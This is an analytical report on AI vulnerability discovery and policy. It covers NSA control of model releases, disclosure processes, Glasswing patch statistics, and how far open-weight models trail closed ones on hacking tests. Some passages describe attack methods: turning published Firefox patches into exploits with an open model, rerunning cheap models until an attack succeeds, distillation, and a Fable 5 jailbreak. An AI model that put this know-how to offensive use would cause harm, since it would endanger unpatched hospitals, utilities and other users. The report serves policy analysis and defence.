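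An unofficial account, *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), reports that private talks had been going on since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google told the government that they had not broken encryption but plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause this work, partly for fear that China would steal it. It is unclear whether all three companies did.

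VandeHei also writes that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models" and compares the NSA's role to "a secret regulatory regime". He doesn't name the models, which may include Fable 5, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6, or say how the agency stopped them. If the report is accurate, the government has been using much of the power over releases that the June order said it was not creating.

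The NSA may have had a conflict of interest in this case, because it breaks codes as well as protecting them. If it had cared only about espionage, it might have kept the weaknesses secret and used them itself. Instead it warned people, and sooner than the companies had expected, according to VandeHei. But the warning did not specify which systems were affected, and the NSA probably knows much more than it has told the public.

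### Britain and China

Axios reports that the NSA's British counterparts have said they have access to Mythos through AISI, a public testing body. AISI also helped test Fable 5's safeguards before that model's release. The British government therefore learns early what American models can do, but it depends on American companies and Washington's permission. The June directive barred all foreign nationals, which would have included British officials. Ball was amazed that the administration wanted to ban Britain from using the best American models.

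China has required providers of generative AI services to file with its internet regulator since 2023, according to SecureWorld. Because filing is mandatory, the rule is formally stricter than the American program. But it applies to commercial services, so it doesn't show which models Chinese intelligence agencies use, or whether companies may refuse to supply those agencies. In 2025 a group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state was using Claude, which suggests that at least some Chinese hackers then considered an American model worth the risk of discovery.

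### What the rules allow a government to do

The June executive order also directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting anyone who uses AI "to illegally access or damage a computer without authorization". The preceding section puts the NSA, whose work includes breaking into foreign computers, in charge of deciding which models are dangerous. If an NSA analyst used Mythos to find a way into an Iranian ministry's network, the US government would call it intelligence work. If an Iranian hacker used the same model and technique against a US government department, the government would call it a crime and Anthropic would call it misuse.

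The developers' terms make a similar distinction. Anthropic's ordinary rules for penetration testing require the target's consent, so if the New York Times report is right, the NSA must be using Mythos under different terms. Defense One writes that the NSA has "carveouts" with Anthropic but does not describe them.

The "all lawful purposes" standard that OpenAI and Google accepted would hardly restrict such work either. "Lawful" presumably means lawful under American law, which allows the NSA to break into computers abroad even where doing so is a crime under local law. Anthropic suffered serious harm for refusing that standard, but the two uses it refused to allow were autonomous weapons and the surveillance of Americans. The three companies' publicly known terms therefore have much the same effect on the hacking of foreign governments.

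## What happens to the software flaws the models find?

When a software maker patches a flaw, everyone who installs the update becomes safer, whichever country they live in. If an intelligence agency keeps the flaw secret instead, it gains a way into other people's machines, but its own citizens stay exposed to anyone else who finds the same flaw. The NSA kept the EternalBlue flaw secret for more than five years. The choice between getting a flaw patched and keeping it secret now comes up far more often, because AI models find flaws by the thousand.

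### The American process

The US government uses the vulnerabilities equities process to decide whether to disclose a software flaw or keep it secret ("equities" are the interests an agency has at stake). The process dates from 2010, and the White House published its charter in November 2017, six months after the WannaCry ransomware attack. A White House official oversees the process. Its review board has members from the CIA, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, the Office of Management and Budget, and the Departments of State, Treasury, Justice, Homeland Security, Energy, Commerce and Defense. The NSA is part of the Defense Department's delegation and runs the secretariat, which receives submissions.

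A flaw goes through five steps:

1. An agency learns of a flaw that is newly discovered and not publicly known. It submits the flaw with a recommendation to disclose it or keep it.
2. The secretariat tells the other members within one business day.
3. Members with a stake have five business days to agree or object. If someone objects, the agencies' experts have seven business days to look for a consensus.
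4. If the experts fail, the board decides, by majority vote if necessary. An agency that loses can appeal to the National Security Council.
5. If the board chooses disclosure, the agency tells the software's maker, within seven business days where possible. If the board keeps the flaw, it reviews the decision every year.

The board has to consider how widely people use the product, how much damage an attacker could do, how likely others are to find the flaw, and whether users would install a patch. It weighs these factors against the flaw's value for intelligence, military operations and police work, taking into account whether the agency has another way to reach the same targets. It also considers the government's relations with industry and other countries.

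The charter makes exceptions, detailed in a classified annex, for some sensitive operations and for flaws covered by agreements with foreign or private partners. An agency keeps its own list of these flaws and reports them to the chair, while the other members learn only how many there are. An agency may also lack the information to submit a flaw. In 2016 the FBI paid an outside party to unlock a dead gunman's iPhone, then said it could not submit the method for review because it had not bought the technical details.

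The public learns very little about the results. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence reported that the government disclosed 39 flaws in fiscal year 2023, ten of which it had first reviewed in earlier years. The office did not publish the number of flaws the government kept secret. In 2015 the NSA said it had historically disclosed more than 91 percent of the flaws that went through its internal review. Even a high disclosure rate leaves a serious risk, because a single undisclosed flaw was enough for EternalBlue to work.

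### China's 48-hour rule

Since September 2021, China has required companies that make software and network equipment to report flaws in their products to its industry ministry within 48 hours of learning of them. The rule also restricts researchers from publishing details before a patch is ready and from sharing undisclosed flaws with foreigners other than the product's maker. It gives the government information about flaws that private companies have found, whereas the American process covers flaws that the government has found or acquired.

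Cary and Del Rosso (2023) found in the Atlantic Council report *Sleight of Hand* that the ministry shares the flaw reports with China's national cyber emergency center, whose partners include a bureau of the Ministry of State Security, the country's main civilian spy agency. Microsoft judged in its *Digital Defense Report* (2022) that a rise in Chinese hackers' use of zero-days probably reflected the rule's first full year.

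This shows that the security services can see the reports, but it is weaker evidence that they have built exploits from them. Microsoft inferred a cause from the timing, and China had other sources of zero-days. In 2018, for example, almost three years before the rule took effect, a researcher won a Chinese hacking contest with an iPhone exploit. MIT Technology Review later reported that the Chinese government had used it to spy on Uyghurs before Apple patched the flaw.

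The rule may also reach flaws found with models that China is not allowed to use. If a Glasswing partner with a Chinese business uses Mythos to find a flaw in its own product, it may have to tell Beijing within two days. Anthropic says serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average, so Beijing could learn of a flaw before it is patched. No case of this has been made public.

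### A private version

On ChinaTalk, Buchanan described Project Glasswing as a private company's attempt to run its own "almost multinational" equities process. The comparison works well for decisions about who hears of a flaw and when, because the partners include fierce competitors that rely on the same code. It works less well for the main question in the American process, which is whether to keep a flaw for use in attacks. Anthropic says its aim is to help defenders, so nobody on its side is supposed to argue for keeping one.

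Partners had at first asked for confidentiality agreements. An Anthropic spokeswoman quoted by Tech Brew said the company had since changed the agreements to let partners share important information more widely. Financial regulators had been privately pressing for this change, according to The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme*.

Sulmeyer supports the government's process but said it is disappointing when an agency discloses a flaw and the vendor is then slow to act. Anthropic tries to prevent such delays mainly by setting a deadline. Its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* says that the company tells the vendor privately and later publishes the flaw, whether or not a patch exists. The limit has been 90 days for all flaws, but for reports sent from January 1, 2027, vendors will have 30 days to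 deal with a serious flaw and 45 days for any other. A vendor that is making progress can ask for another 14 days. For a flaw that attackers are already exploiting, the target is seven days. Once a patch is out, Anthropic generally waits 30 days before publishing full technical details, so that users have time to install it.

Anthropic can delay publishing a flaw for "a compelling security-related reason", which it does not define. A government might offer such a reason. But the exception covers only disclosure to the public, and the policy still commits Anthropic to telling the software's maker as soon as possible.

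Anthropic has also made it harder to drop a finding without anyone noticing. For each flaw it has reported or plans to report, it publishes a hash, a string of characters computed from the details that does not reveal them. When the details come out, anyone can check that they match the hash. In *About this dashboard* (2026), Anthropic promises never to remove a hash, so outsiders can see how many findings are still secret. The American process has nothing like this, although Anthropic's system only covers findings that the company enters.

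### Found, reported and patched

The best public figures come from Anthropic's own scan of open-source software. Anthropic (2026) keeps the November figures on a dashboard, and Openwall (2026), a security mailing list, preserved the May counts of reports and patches.

| | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
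| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reports patched | 6% | 12% |

By November, outside security firms had checked 6,376 of the candidates and confirmed 6,009, or 94 percent. But Anthropic sent 3,225 of its 5,087 reports to maintainers without this check, so some may be false alarms. It also lowered its totals in November after finding that many reports duplicated others.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier complained that almost nothing had been patched and that there was "something fishy about the data". Anthropic had given three reasons in May for the low number of patches: most of the reports were recent, some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and many maintainers were overloaded. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down.

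The first explanation no longer covers the older reports. Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws by May, but only 629 patches were known by November. Even if every patch fixed one of those flaws, nearly a thousand would have stayed open for more than five months, though duplicates and unannounced fixes would reduce that number. In November, Anthropic told the maintainers of overdue serious flaws that they had 30 more days. *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (Zorz, 2026) pointed out that those flaws had already passed a 90-day deadline.

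Organizations fix their own code much faster. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. Businesses using Claude Opus 4.7, a public model, patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

Anthropic has a stockpile of sorts, because it confirms flaws faster than it can report them. Its ledger has 7,349 entries, about 2,260 more than the number of flaws reported. Some of the difference consists of duplicates and withdrawn findings, but the rest are flaws that the software's maintainers may not know about. Anthropic does not want to keep them, but a spy who obtained the list could still use it.

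Anthropic's scan accounts for only part of the total. Hendrix and Faler (2026), in *Bugmageddon?*, report that the world's count of publicly disclosed flaws for the year passed 100,000 on November 13, more than double the total for 2025. According to a report cited by Gil (2026), in *AI May Be Breaking Everything Because It’s Finding Too Many Things*, the NSA and bank executives told members of Congress that the rush to patch flaws had caused a series of outages, including in the NSA's own systems.

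In July the White House launched Gold Eagle, a program to find software flaws with AI, rank them and patch them faster (Muncaster, 2026, *US Launches Gold Eagle to Coordinate AI-Driven Vulnerability Management*). Experts interviewed for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) thought the government had promised too much, but that the program could help organizations decide what to patch first. In October, Anthropic (2026) conceded that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough.

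### Can an agency keep what it finds?

No publicly known rule stops an agency with access to a model from keeping secret the flaws it finds. Anthropic's disclosure policy covers flaws that Anthropic discovers, not those its customers discover. Its contract with the NSA might cover those, but the terms are secret.

The equities process applies to the NSA, so the agency should submit any new zero-day it finds with Mythos. But the process requires only a review, and the board may decide to keep the flaw secret. The process also rests on presidential policy, so a president can change it without Congress. And if an AI company's contract restricted what the NSA could reveal, a flaw found with that company's model might fall under the exception for partner agreements. It is unknown whether any contract does this.

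Volume may be a bigger problem than loopholes. Anthropic's 5,087 reports in about a year come to roughly twenty per working day. If the NSA found flaws at that rate, a board that normally meets once a month could not debate each one. It would need default rules, such as automatic disclosure for anything in common American software. *After the Flood* (2026), by Michael Daniel and Jason Healey, argues that the coming surge in flaws requires changes to the process, which Daniel oversaw as President Obama's cybersecurity coordinator. Daniel and Healey also recall that the NSA's own hackers wanted to disclose some of the most dangerous flaws, so the agency doesn't always argue for secrecy.

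A good model creates another gap in the equities process, which governs flaws an agency already knows about and was not designed for an agency that can find new ones on demand. An agency could leave a foreign product unexamined until it needed a way in, then have the model look for a flaw. Until then, it would have nothing to submit.

Britain has its own equities process, which its signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, described publicly in 2018. It starts from a presumption that disclosure is in the national interest, but it also allows the agency to keep a flaw secret. China's rule gets information about flaws to the government but doesn't oblige the security services to help fix them.

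### How fast a stockpile shrinks

A secret flaw loses its value when someone else finds it and gets it fixed. RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) studied more than 200 zero-day exploits and estimated that outsiders find and disclose about 5.7 percent of a stockpile in a year. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) studied flaws that had been reported to software makers and found that at least two people had independently discovered 15 to 20 percent of them within a year. The studies measured different things, since RAND's exploits came from a group that kept them secret, while the reported flaws were in products that many researchers were already searching.

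Suppose an agency holds 100 flaws and others find a share r of the remaining ones each year. If every rediscovery leads to a patch, the number left after t years is:

100 × (1 − r)^t

| Share rediscovered each year | Left after 1 year | After 2 years | After 5 years | Time until half are gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% (RAND's estimate) | 94 | 89 | 75 | 11.8 years |
| 20% | 80 | 64 | 33 | 3.1 years |
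| 80% (hypothetical) | 20 | 4 | 0 | 5 months |

At 5.7 percent, a stockpile is a long-term investment. At 80 percent, the agency would have to use most of its flaws within months.

Some flaws are easier to find than others, but the formula treats them all the same. Suppose half the stock has an 80 percent chance of rediscovery each year and the other half has a 5 percent chance. Applying the average of 42.5 percent to every flaw would predict that 33 percent of the stock remains after two years. The correct figure is 47 percent, nearly all from the harder half. AI may therefore rediscover the easy flaws in a stockpile quickly but miss the rest until a better model is released.

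Rediscovery also doesn't always lead to a patch. If a rival's spies find the flaw, they may keep it secret too, and then each side can use it against the other's country. RAND counted only rediscoveries that became public, so the true rediscovery rate was probably higher than 5.7 percent even in 2017.

### Why AI should raise the rate

Many more people can now search software thoroughly for flaws, and they use a small number of models that may tend to find the same ones. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) gives these as part of the reason for the shorter deadlines. The company is seeing more rediscovery as models improve and no longer expects a reported flaw to stay private for 90 days.

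It gives no figure, and both 2017 estimates predate today's models. The other evidence is suggestive at best. Many of Anthropic's reports duplicated its own findings, but those findings came from one company's related models. In Anthropic's tests after the Fable 5 jailbreak, several rival models found the same flaws as Fable 5, but they had been given the same tasks.

The chance that two searchers find the same flaw also depends on how many undiscovered flaws a program has. If it has ten, two good searchers will soon find the same ones, but if it has ten thousand, their finds may rarely overlap, and a flaw that a spy agency relies on could survive years of intensive searching. Anthropic's 37,966 candidate flaws suggest that open-source software as a whole has a great many, although a heavily checked program like curl seems to have few that current models can find.

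If others find the same flaws at a higher rate, an agency gives up less by disclosing a flaw, since it would be more likely to lose the use of it soon anyway. Disclosure also protects the public more, since criminals would be more likely to find the flaw. So a board that follows its own criteria should disclose more. But an agency that expects to lose its flaws soon also has a reason to use them immediately, which could mean more intrusions in the meantime.

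### Refilling the stock

*AI Could Shrink the Supply of Exploits Governments Rely On* (Ofonagoro, 2026) describes how faster discovery could leave governments with fewer exploits. Faster discovery could also help them find replacements. If an agency adds f new flaws a year and loses a fraction r of its stock each year, the stock settles at f/r. To keep 100 flaws, it needs about 6 new ones a year when r is 5.7 percent, and 80 when r is 80 percent.

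Eighty serious zero-days a year would once have been a lot for most agencies, but that number looks much less daunting now that OpenAI's staff have used a single model to find over 400 flaws in the core of one operating system. The replacements may also be better. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) found that AI is changing the types of flaws people discover as well as the pace. In *Google*, an article on the study, Kovacs (2026) reports that flaws found by AI are more likely to let an attacker run code on a machine remotely, as EternalBlue did.

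An agency still has to turn each flaw into a reliable exploit and find a target that runs the affected software. But if r rises sharply, a large collection of old flaws will be worth less and continuous access to a leading model will be worth more. A state could lose much of a stockpile it spent decades building, though it could replace those losses within months if it had the best model.

### When word gets out

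A leak can raise the chance of rediscovery very quickly. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a software developer whose AI agents needed only a rough idea of an unpublished flaw to find a way to exploit it, well before the public patch was available. Open-source projects often share news of a flaw privately while they prepare a fix, which is much riskier if an AI agent can find the flaw from a rumor.

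Schneier also quotes the programmer Simon Willison, who thinks such projects need new procedures if a flaw can become an exploit this fast.

Suppose a maintainer has 30 days to fix a serious flaw and word of it gets out on day three. The remaining 27 days then offer little protection, because an attacker's model may find the flaw long before the patch is ready. If the maintainer rushes out a fix, they have less time to test it, and users still have to install it. An intelligence agency secretly holding the same flaw would also have to hurry to use it on each target before the patch arrived.

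## Does withholding buy time for defenders?

Withholding bought some defenders five to seven months in 2026. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7. By mid-September anyone could download GLM-5.3, a Chinese model that Anthropic considers similarly able to build exploits. In early November the Beijing company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which attacks simulated networks about as well as Mythos 5. A browser maker can fix many flaws in that time, but a factory that updates its control systems once a year may not fix any.

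### Defenders first

The argument for selective access is older than Mythos. *Asymmetry by Design*, a 2025 report from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), calls the idea differential access and argues that developers should decide who gets a model's hacking abilities in a way that helps defenders more than attackers. The report describes three approaches, depending on the risk. Developers should encourage everyone to use low-risk abilities. They should control the distribution of medium-risk abilities and give certain defenders priority. They should refuse access to the most dangerous abilities by default, but make exceptions for some defenders.

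Proponents of withholding assume that attackers will get similar abilities sooner or later, so the aim is to let defenders act first. Suppose the email server software used by 10,000 hospitals has an undiscovered flaw. If everyone gets a capable model on the same day, an attacker may need only a day to write a working exploit, while the software's maker has to write and test a patch and then 10,000 hospitals have to install it. If the maker gets the model six months earlier, most of the hospitals may have installed the patch before any attacker starts looking for the flaw.

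Anthropic gives the same reason for Project Glasswing. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) says the program let trusted defenders find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before malicious actors had comparable models. The benefit depends largely on how long attackers had to wait for those models.

### How far behind are the open-weight models?

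In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated how many months open-weight models trail closed ones in hacking skill. Testers measured an open-weight model's skill, looked for the earlier closed model that had done about as well, and counted the months between the two release dates. They gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, ranging from problems for someone with a technical background but little security experience to problems for an expert with more than ten years of it. They also ran the models on cyber ranges, including The Last Ones.

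The table shows these pairs and two later comparisons.

| Test | Open-weight model | Closed model with a similar result | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, short tasks, July | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| AISI, short tasks, July | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 5 months |
| AISI, ranges, July | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
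| AISI, The Last Ones, July | DeepSeek V4-Pro | None (it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5) | More than 7 months |
| Epoch AI, cyber index, October | GLM-5.3 | The best closed models of the time | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, three new ranges, December | Kimi K3.1 Pro (October 2026) | Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) | 4 to 5 months |

AISI summarized its July results as a lag of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The newer estimate slightly understates the spread in the results because it leaves out DeepSeek V4-Pro's poor performance on The Last Ones, a cyber range. AISI gives cyber ranges less weight because it has few of them and because a model that stalls on one may lack either hacking skill or the ability to stick to a long plan. The open-weight models might also have done slightly better if the testers had tuned the setup for them.

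The July estimate doesn't predict how long later models will stay ahead. The method can only measure the lag behind closed models that open-weight models have already matched, and by July those were all from February or earlier. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made a much larger jump in April. No open-weight model had caught up with them by July, so the testers knew only that the lag behind those two would be at least three months.

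The next model they tried was Moonshot's Kimi K3, released on July 16. In a joint British and American assessment, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found that it reached an average of step 17 of 32 on The Last Ones, while the best American models reached 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten runs. On the browser flaws in ExploitBench, it never managed to run its own code, while the best models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. The testers called these results preliminary because the way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests they could run.

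The lag depends heavily on how it is measured. Kimi K3 was only about three months behind Mythos Preview in first completing The Last Ones, but it was still far behind on ExploitBench.

GLM-5.3, made by Zhipu AI, came closer. Fasano and colleagues wrote on September 29 that models comparable to Mythos Preview "have now arrived". In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry used Epoch AI's index of hacking tests and found GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of six or seven months earlier. Those models may be slightly older than Mythos Preview, so Anthropic's claim may have been a little early. Anthropic competes with Zhipu and has reasons to stress the danger of free rivals, but the two assessments differ by only a month or two.

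In the newest result, from December 8, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the two models did about equally well on three new ranges with better security than The Last Ones. One range, Doing Life, is a small company network with antivirus software on every machine, weak login methods switched off and signed network traffic (Faisal, *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*, 2026). Kimi finished it in 3 of 10 runs and Mythos 5 in 2 of 10 (AIAIAI.FYI, *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5*, 2026), which is too few runs to show a difference between the models. A successful run with Kimi cost about $42.

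AISI had to switch off Mythos 5's safeguards to run this test. It used the version of Kimi that Moonshot offers to everyone, which refused no requests.

Neither model finished Zero Energy, the range that AISI had just seen OpenAI's two Astra models solve. AISI concluded that the gap has broadly held while the hacking ability of models anyone can download has risen. A constant gap gives defenders a similar head start with each new closed model, but as downloadable models improve, an organization that wastes its head start faces a more capable attacker than it would have a year earlier.

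### What Moonshot took out

*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes how Moonshot tried to withhold some of its model's hacking ability without withholding the model itself. The company noticed that the model got steadily better at exploiting flaws during training, though nobody had set out to teach it hacking. Moonshot traced the skill to security material in the general training data and to security problems among the exercises the model later practiced on. It removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

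Moonshot then compared the released model with a version trained without the cuts. The test used recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, with the usual protections switched on. Each model got the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run the model's code. The uncut version solved 90.5 percent of the tasks and the released one 81 percent. The older Kimi K3 solved 33.3 percent, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

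The cuts doubled the failure rate, from 9.5 to 19 percent, but undid only about a sixth of the improvement since Kimi K3. Hacking ability seems to come mostly from being good at code, which a company can't remove without ruining the product. Anyone with the weights could presumably also train the model on security material again.

The 81 percent is hard to compare with other scores. Kimi K3 solved a third of Moonshot's tasks, but it never achieved the same result on the browser flaws in the British and American test. Moonshot's test is therefore probably easier, or at least very different. Because the model got a hint about a known flaw, the score measures how well it builds exploits and is weak evidence of how well it finds zero-days. Building exploits for known flaws is still useful to an attacker who has just read a security notice and wants to strike before people update.

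Moonshot's stated principle is that open-weight models should not extend the limit of what AI can do in hacking. It says that K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months, and that hacking ability should spread gradually so that people who maintain old code, for instance, have time to check it. Outsiders can't verify the comparison, since Moonshot made it on its own test. The principle also does little if other companies don't follow it. DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1-Flash scored 85.7 percent on the same test, so an attacker who found K3.1 Pro too limited could have downloaded a more capable model.

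The cuts may partly explain why K3.1 Pro trails by more in hacking than in general ability. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts the model 93 days behind the best closed models overall, but that figure comes from a different kind of test, so the comparison is rough.

### Rivals, cheap models and copies

Anthropic could not decide alone how long defenders had, because other companies were building similar models. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came out in the same month as Mythos Preview. By the summer, four publicly available closed models had completed The Last Ones. Their makers could still refuse requests and ban users, so these models were less useful to an attacker than open-weight ones. But a company that withholds a model gives defenders little extra time unless its closest rivals also restrict theirs.

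Secret programs may end defenders' head start even earlier. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reports that by most assessments, China either already has such capabilities or will have them in slightly less than a year.

Cheap models are another way around a restriction. Johnson (2026) reports in *AI’s ‘middle class’ has gotten dramatically better at hacking* that mid-priced and open-weight models tested by the security company XBOW could complete moderately complex hacking jobs that they had got lost in six months earlier. Albert Ziegler, XBOW's head of AI, pointed out that a user can afford to run a cheap model many more times than a better one, and that the cheap model can then outperform it.

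The arithmetic supports Ziegler. If a model succeeds with probability p on each try and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in n tries is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

Kimi K3 succeeded on The Last Ones in one of ten tries. A model with a 10 percent success rate has a 65 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries and a 90 percent chance in 22. At advertised prices, one long run on AISI's ranges cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Repetition doesn't help with a task the model can't do at all, and a real security team would probably notice an intruder who fails 21 times. Repetition works best for jobs the attacker can do in private, such as building an exploit.

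A rival could also steal the weights. No one has publicly reported a theft of Mythos's weights, but a rival may not need them if it can use distillation, which means training its own model on another model's answers. Michael Kratsios, a White House science official, has accused Moonshot of secretly doing this to Anthropic's Fable on a large scale, according to the news site Forkast. The public version of Fable refuses most hacking requests, so its answers would be a poor source of exploits. But if Moonshot is right that hacking skill comes along with coding skill, a company that copied Fable's coding skill could get much of the hacking skill too.

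### Can anyone patch in five months?

A head start protects a user only if the whole repair finishes before attackers get a comparable model:

time to find the flaw + time to write the patch + time to install it < length of the window

The times in the next table are invented, though the two-week patch time matches Anthropic's average for the serious flaws that maintainers did fix.

| | Find and report | Write the patch | Install it | Total | Done within 5 months (150 days)? | Within 7 months (210 days)? |
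|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large software company with automatic updates | 30 days | 14 days | 14 days | 58 days | Yes | Yes |
| Volunteer project with slow users | 30 days | 100 days | 60 days | 190 days | No | Yes |
| Factory that stops for maintenance once a year | 30 days | 60 days | 180 days on average | 270 days | No | No |
| Abandoned software | 30 days | Never | Never | None | No | No |

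Real projects have often patched flaws more slowly than the second row shows. Going by the counts of reported and patched flaws, at least several hundred of the flaws Anthropic had reported by May were probably still unpatched in November, when Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out.

Industrial and medical equipment is even harder to patch. *Anthropic's Nuclear Bomb* (Krishnan, 2026) points out that nobody can halt a reactor for every patch or push an update to a pacemaker inside a patient. Most water utilities and hospital networks also can't afford staff who could act quickly on the flaws a model finds. About 85 percent of critical infrastructure in the United States is privately owned, and Congress has failed for two decades to make its owners share information about threats.

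Krishnan admires the Federal Aviation Administration's power to ground a whole fleet of aircraft as soon as it learns of a dangerous fault. A similar power over utilities would make owners act faster, but it wouldn't change how long engineers need to test a patch on a turbine. For such equipment he would mostly build manual fallbacks, like the manual controls Ukraine used to restore power in 2015.

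Abandoned software has no maintainer to receive a vulnerability report, so more time helps only if somebody removes the program or takes over maintaining it. They first have to know that they are using it, and small organizations often don't.

Even when developers fix a flaw quickly, attackers may be able to exploit it before users get the update. Firefox is open source, so its developers publish the code of a fix before the finished update reaches users. Attackers can identify the flaw from that code, so they don't need a zero-day. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, used GLM-5.3 to turn such fixes into exploits that needed a single click from the victim. This worked for six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each.

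This makes the benefit of a head start very uneven. When a Glasswing partner fixes a flaw, people who install the update are safer. People who don't may end up worse off, because the published patch shows attackers where to look for the flaw, and by autumn attackers had a free model that could search for it. WannaCry, too, hit people who hadn't installed a patch.

By October, security responders were struggling to keep up with repairs. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) discusses a run of critical flaws in the programming language PHP, the coding platform GitLab and other widely used software, which some called Black October. Lambert took reports of overstretched responders as a sign that the system was working and that more people were joining the effort to patch the internet. That may be right, but overstretched staff also make mistakes, and the rush to patch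 had already caused outages.

### Who gets the head start

Critics of selective access say that it protects favored firms first, and the dates support them. The original Glasswing partners had Mythos for over five months before GLM-5.3 appeared, but the 150 or so organizations that joined on June 2 had it for at most three and a half. People who had to wait for Anthropic's open applications on October 6 got Mythos after attackers could download GLM-5.3, but about four weeks before attackers could download Kimi K3.1 Pro. OpenAI's program was open to more people earlier, but with weaker models.

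Withholding can protect more than the favored firms, because their patches also reach outsiders, such as a clinic that isn't part of Glasswing. But those patches don't fix flaws in the clinic's own setup, such as an old server or a badly configured login page. *the dual use gap*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that offense "scales across weak targets", while defense has to work within each organization's own messy systems.

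The people who came up with differential access agree with much of this. They argued in Lawfare that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had a concrete plan for turning access into defense at the organizations that need it most. In *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt call the two programs important but limited, and want the federal government to lead. An article in War on the Rocks proposes giving infrastructure operators full-strength tools under logged and audited access, with emergency sign-up after a major incident. These are arguments for a better program rather than for general release. Releasing the model to everyone in April would have given it to attackers as well as to the clinic, which had no staff to use it.

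### Dependence on American companies

Governments outside the programs also object that if only American models can find the flaws in their power grids, they depend on companies that Washington can overrule. Washington did so in June, when it barred all foreigners from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic switched off both models within hours of the order. Defenders of selective access can rightly say that these countries already ran American operating systems and get the patches for those at the same time as everyone else, but an operating system, unlike these models, keeps running after a diplomatic quarrel.

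Open-weight models offer an alternative, which for now is mostly Chinese. Raschka puts Amazon's Ergo, an American open-weight model, 177 days behind the best closed models in general ability. A government that wants independence but distrusts Chinese software has to accept a model about three months behind China's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Withholding by American companies may well push other countries toward Chinese models, a drawback that a developer thinking only about misuse would overlook.

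### Taking the company's word

Outside researchers can't test a model they don't have. This was partly what Bruce Schneier was complaining about when he said Anthropic's patch data looked fishy. *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) found other security professionals troubled by the lack of truly independent review. When Anthropic's chief executive warned that a swarm of AI agents might take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months, Ciaran Martin, the former head of Britain's NCSC, called this "not a credible warning" because the chief executive hadn't explained how the attack would work or how it would survive the police.

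The two government institutes partly answer this objection. AISI's own tests of Mythos Preview, GPT-6 Astra and the open-weight models broadly confirm that the models are as capable as their developers say. However, AISI chooses what to publish and depends on the companies for access. Its tests also can't show whether the flaws found under Glasswing were serious or how many machines are safer. A developer could meet the objection without releasing anything, by letting a few university groups test the model and audit a sample of its findings.

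Open weights make checking easier. Since November, any researcher with enough computing power has been able to test Kimi K3.1 Pro. But nobody outside the company can repeat Moonshot's comparison with the uncut version, which Moonshot has not released.

### A tool that others lack

Withholding a model protects the public, but it also gives an advantage to whoever has access, including the NSA, because a model, like a zero-day, is most valuable while rivals lack it. As long as access stays exclusive, rivals have more reason to steal the model and governments more reason to demand it.

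Two things limit this. Defenders with access to a withheld model use up its value by fixing the flaws it can find, and exclusive access to any one model has lasted only months. According to Krishnan, Anthropic estimated in April that others would match Mythos Preview within 6 to 18 months, and GLM-5.3 arrived at about the low end of that range.

But an agency with early access to each new release could stay about five months ahead of the free models indefinitely, if the gap holds. Its advantage would then come from its relationship with the developer, so shortening the exclusive period of one model would do little to reduce it.

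### Would open release help attackers faster?

Supporters of open release argue that defenders outnumber attackers and that a free model lets all the defenders work at once. Moonshot makes a similar argument, and Fasano and colleagues accept that GLM-5.3 can benefit defenders too. The company behind an open-weight model also can't cut off a hospital that runs its own copy, or read the hospital's data.

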